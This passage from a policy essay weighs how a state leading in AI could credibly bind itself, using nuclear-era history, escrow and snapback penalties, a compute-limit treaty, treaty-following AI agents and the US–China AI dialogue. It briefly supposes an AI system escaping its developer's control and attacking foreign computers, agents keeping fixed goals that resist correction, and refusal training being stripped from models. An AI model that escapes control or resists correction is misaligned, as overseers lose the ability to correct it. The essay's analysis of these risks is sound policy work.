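The US nuclear monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, and Washington responded with an airlift. The United States therefore had a large lead in one weapon but no decisive strategic advantage.

American promises to Britain are a more direct test of whether a leading state keeps its commitments. In 1943 President Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone without the other's consent, and in 1944 they agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. The United States obtained British consent before bombing Hiroshima. But in August 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the wartime agreements, passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. In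 January 1948 Britain also gave up its right of consent. Britain depended heavily on American money and could do little except build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

On 14 June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the controls were working.

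Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and negotiate controls later. Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and factories before the Americans gave up their bombs, while Gromyko's required the Americans to give up their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union would then admit inspectors. In December ten of the commission's twelve members supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan failed. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and might not have accepted any plan that stopped that work.

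The analogy with AI fails in several ways. The United States needed years to produce a few hundred bombs, whereas a developer with enough chips can run many copies of an AI model as soon as it is trained. Unlike a bomb, an AI model may also help design a better version of itself. These differences could make an AI lead more powerful and perhaps self-reinforcing. But China and Russia already have nuclear weapons, and the present AI lead is a matter of months. Private companies own the leading American models, although Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of the AI company Google DeepMind as part of American state power.

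The nuclear history probably does carry over in one respect, because a government that relies on its AI lead may also be wrong about how long that lead will last. In 1948 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but it had one in 1949.

### Promises, penalties and deposits

Proposals for binding a leading state in advance would either penalize it for breaking its promise or make breaking it impossible. Many rely on costly signals, actions that a state would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. Patell and Guest conclude that money spent regardless of what happens later does little to show restraint, because an aggressive state would spend it too. Such a state has even more to gain from avoiding an attack before its advantage arrives. A signal of restraint therefore needs a penalty that depends on whether the state breaks its promise.

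Changes to American law and policy could create a modest penalty for breaking international commitments. Congress could forbid the Defense Department to hide AI-derived weapons from most of its oversight committees, and the president could announce a policy against striking first. Rivals might then learn more about American intentions, and a president who ignored these rules would face more opposition at home. But the next president could revoke the policy, and a later Congress could repeal the law.

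A larger penalty could come from escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This would require a host that both sides trust and enough chips that losing them would hurt. The United States could undo the arrangement by building replacements at home or by capturing the chips during its attack.

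Russia's experience suggests that deposits of this kind may not deter a state. Its opponents could freeze much of its central bank's reserves in 2022, and it invaded Ukraine anyway. Russian leaders may not have expected to lose access to the money, so an explicit, agreed deposit might deter more. They may also have thought that Ukraine was worth the risk.

A penalty could also take effect automatically. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a mechanism of this kind, known as snapback. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the following month, but Russia and China refused to recognise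 them. Drafters can thus protect a penalty from a veto, but they cannot force a great power to enforce it.

Patell and Guest imagine a physical equivalent, such as a switch that would cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. They accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. An adversary might also fake the signal, and the United States could build new systems without the switch.

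### Verification and an agreement between Washington and Beijing

If the leader agreed to limit its AI instead, its rivals would have to check that the systems they knew about were harmless and that no others existed. Patell and Guest consider both checks very difficult. Outsiders would need to examine models that the developer wants to keep secret, and anyone with full access to a model can cheaply remove much of its training to refuse requests. Ruling out hidden models might require tracking most of the computing power in the country.

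Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute build their proposed treaty around that kind of tracking. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict how much computation anyone could use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent superintelligence from escaping human control, but the limits would also prevent any country from gaining a decisive lead.

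| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Several existing models exceed the treaty's upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limit.

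Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this plan requires the United States to give up its lead, and they see no political will for that yet. Either Washington or Beijing could undo the plan alone. The treaty provides for sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt forbidden projects, but a coalition that relies on two great powers to enforce its rules would have trouble enforcing them against either one. Other members would face the same sanctioners' dilemma that has protected dominant powers elsewhere.

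Under some proposals, each member would hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop their work by withholding the key. Finke assumes no such system exists and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The terms for leaving would therefore matter a lot. Finke looked at eight treaties or groups of treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty would end. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest expansion of a major AI data centre so far, which took around four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started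 building one.

A four-month notice period is shorter than those in most of the treaties Finke cites for comparison, and shorter than the seven-month American lead. A leader could perhaps give notice, wait and resume development while still ahead. The United States waited out the ABM Treaty's six-month notice period, then began building missile defences within two days. But missile defences take years to finish, which gives rivals more time than a training run might. A longer notice period would protect rivals better but make the leader less willing to join.

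Finke suggests a member might also claim a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider came close to overtaking it. That argument looks weak because the Vienna Convention requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and this one is easy to foresee.

### AI agents that follow treaties

A government's rivals could ask it to use AI systems that refuse to help break the law, rather than rely on the government to obey it. In 2025, the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed treaty-following AI. States would agree on a treaty to guide their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and design the agents to reject instructions that violate it. Patell and Guest similarly suggest that American developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave.

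If treaty-following AI agents worked, they would replace one of the restraints that automation might remove, because a government that needed AI to plan an attack would again depend on something that could refuse to take part. The agents would also keep refusing after an election, as long as nobody changed them, so they could help with type shift as well as power shift.

But developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests. Even a system that did refuse might help with ordinary research that others later turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Preventing this would mean keeping some of an AI's goals unchanged across many generations. Patell and Guest consider this risky because people may need to correct mistakes in those goals, and a malicious government could use the same method to preserve its own aims.

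The agents would also have to interpret the law. The United States justified its February 2026 attack on Iran partly as the continuation of an existing war. An agent that accepted this reading would have helped with the attack, while one that rejected it would have overruled the elected government on a contested legal question. Few governments would buy a system that could overrule them for their armed forces. The treaty would need to specify who settles such disputes. The government running the system could still retrain it or switch to another one, and someone could feed the agent false reports of an enemy attack.

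### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals. Officials from both countries discussed AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years. They resumed after Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

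In September Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents, but the talks did not cover US controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first session on AI was part of that month's trade negotiations. After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the US statement uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese statement uses "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

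Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

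Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency described Xi's position more loosely, as cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which actions count as major or how anyone would check compliance. In Patell and Guest's terms, this is cheap talk, because no one could prove that either leader had broken the promise.

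The incident channel has better prospects. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers, both governments would use the channel to keep the accident from being mistaken for an act of war. A government might still hide an incident that embarrassed it or revealed how advanced its systems were. The channel also needs officials who can judge what has happened. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and act on the results, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process".

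Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the AI dialogue by early December, although their armed forces held talks in November on crisis communication and on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. A memorandum on preventing military accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They have announced no limits on how capable either country's AI may become, and VOA reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
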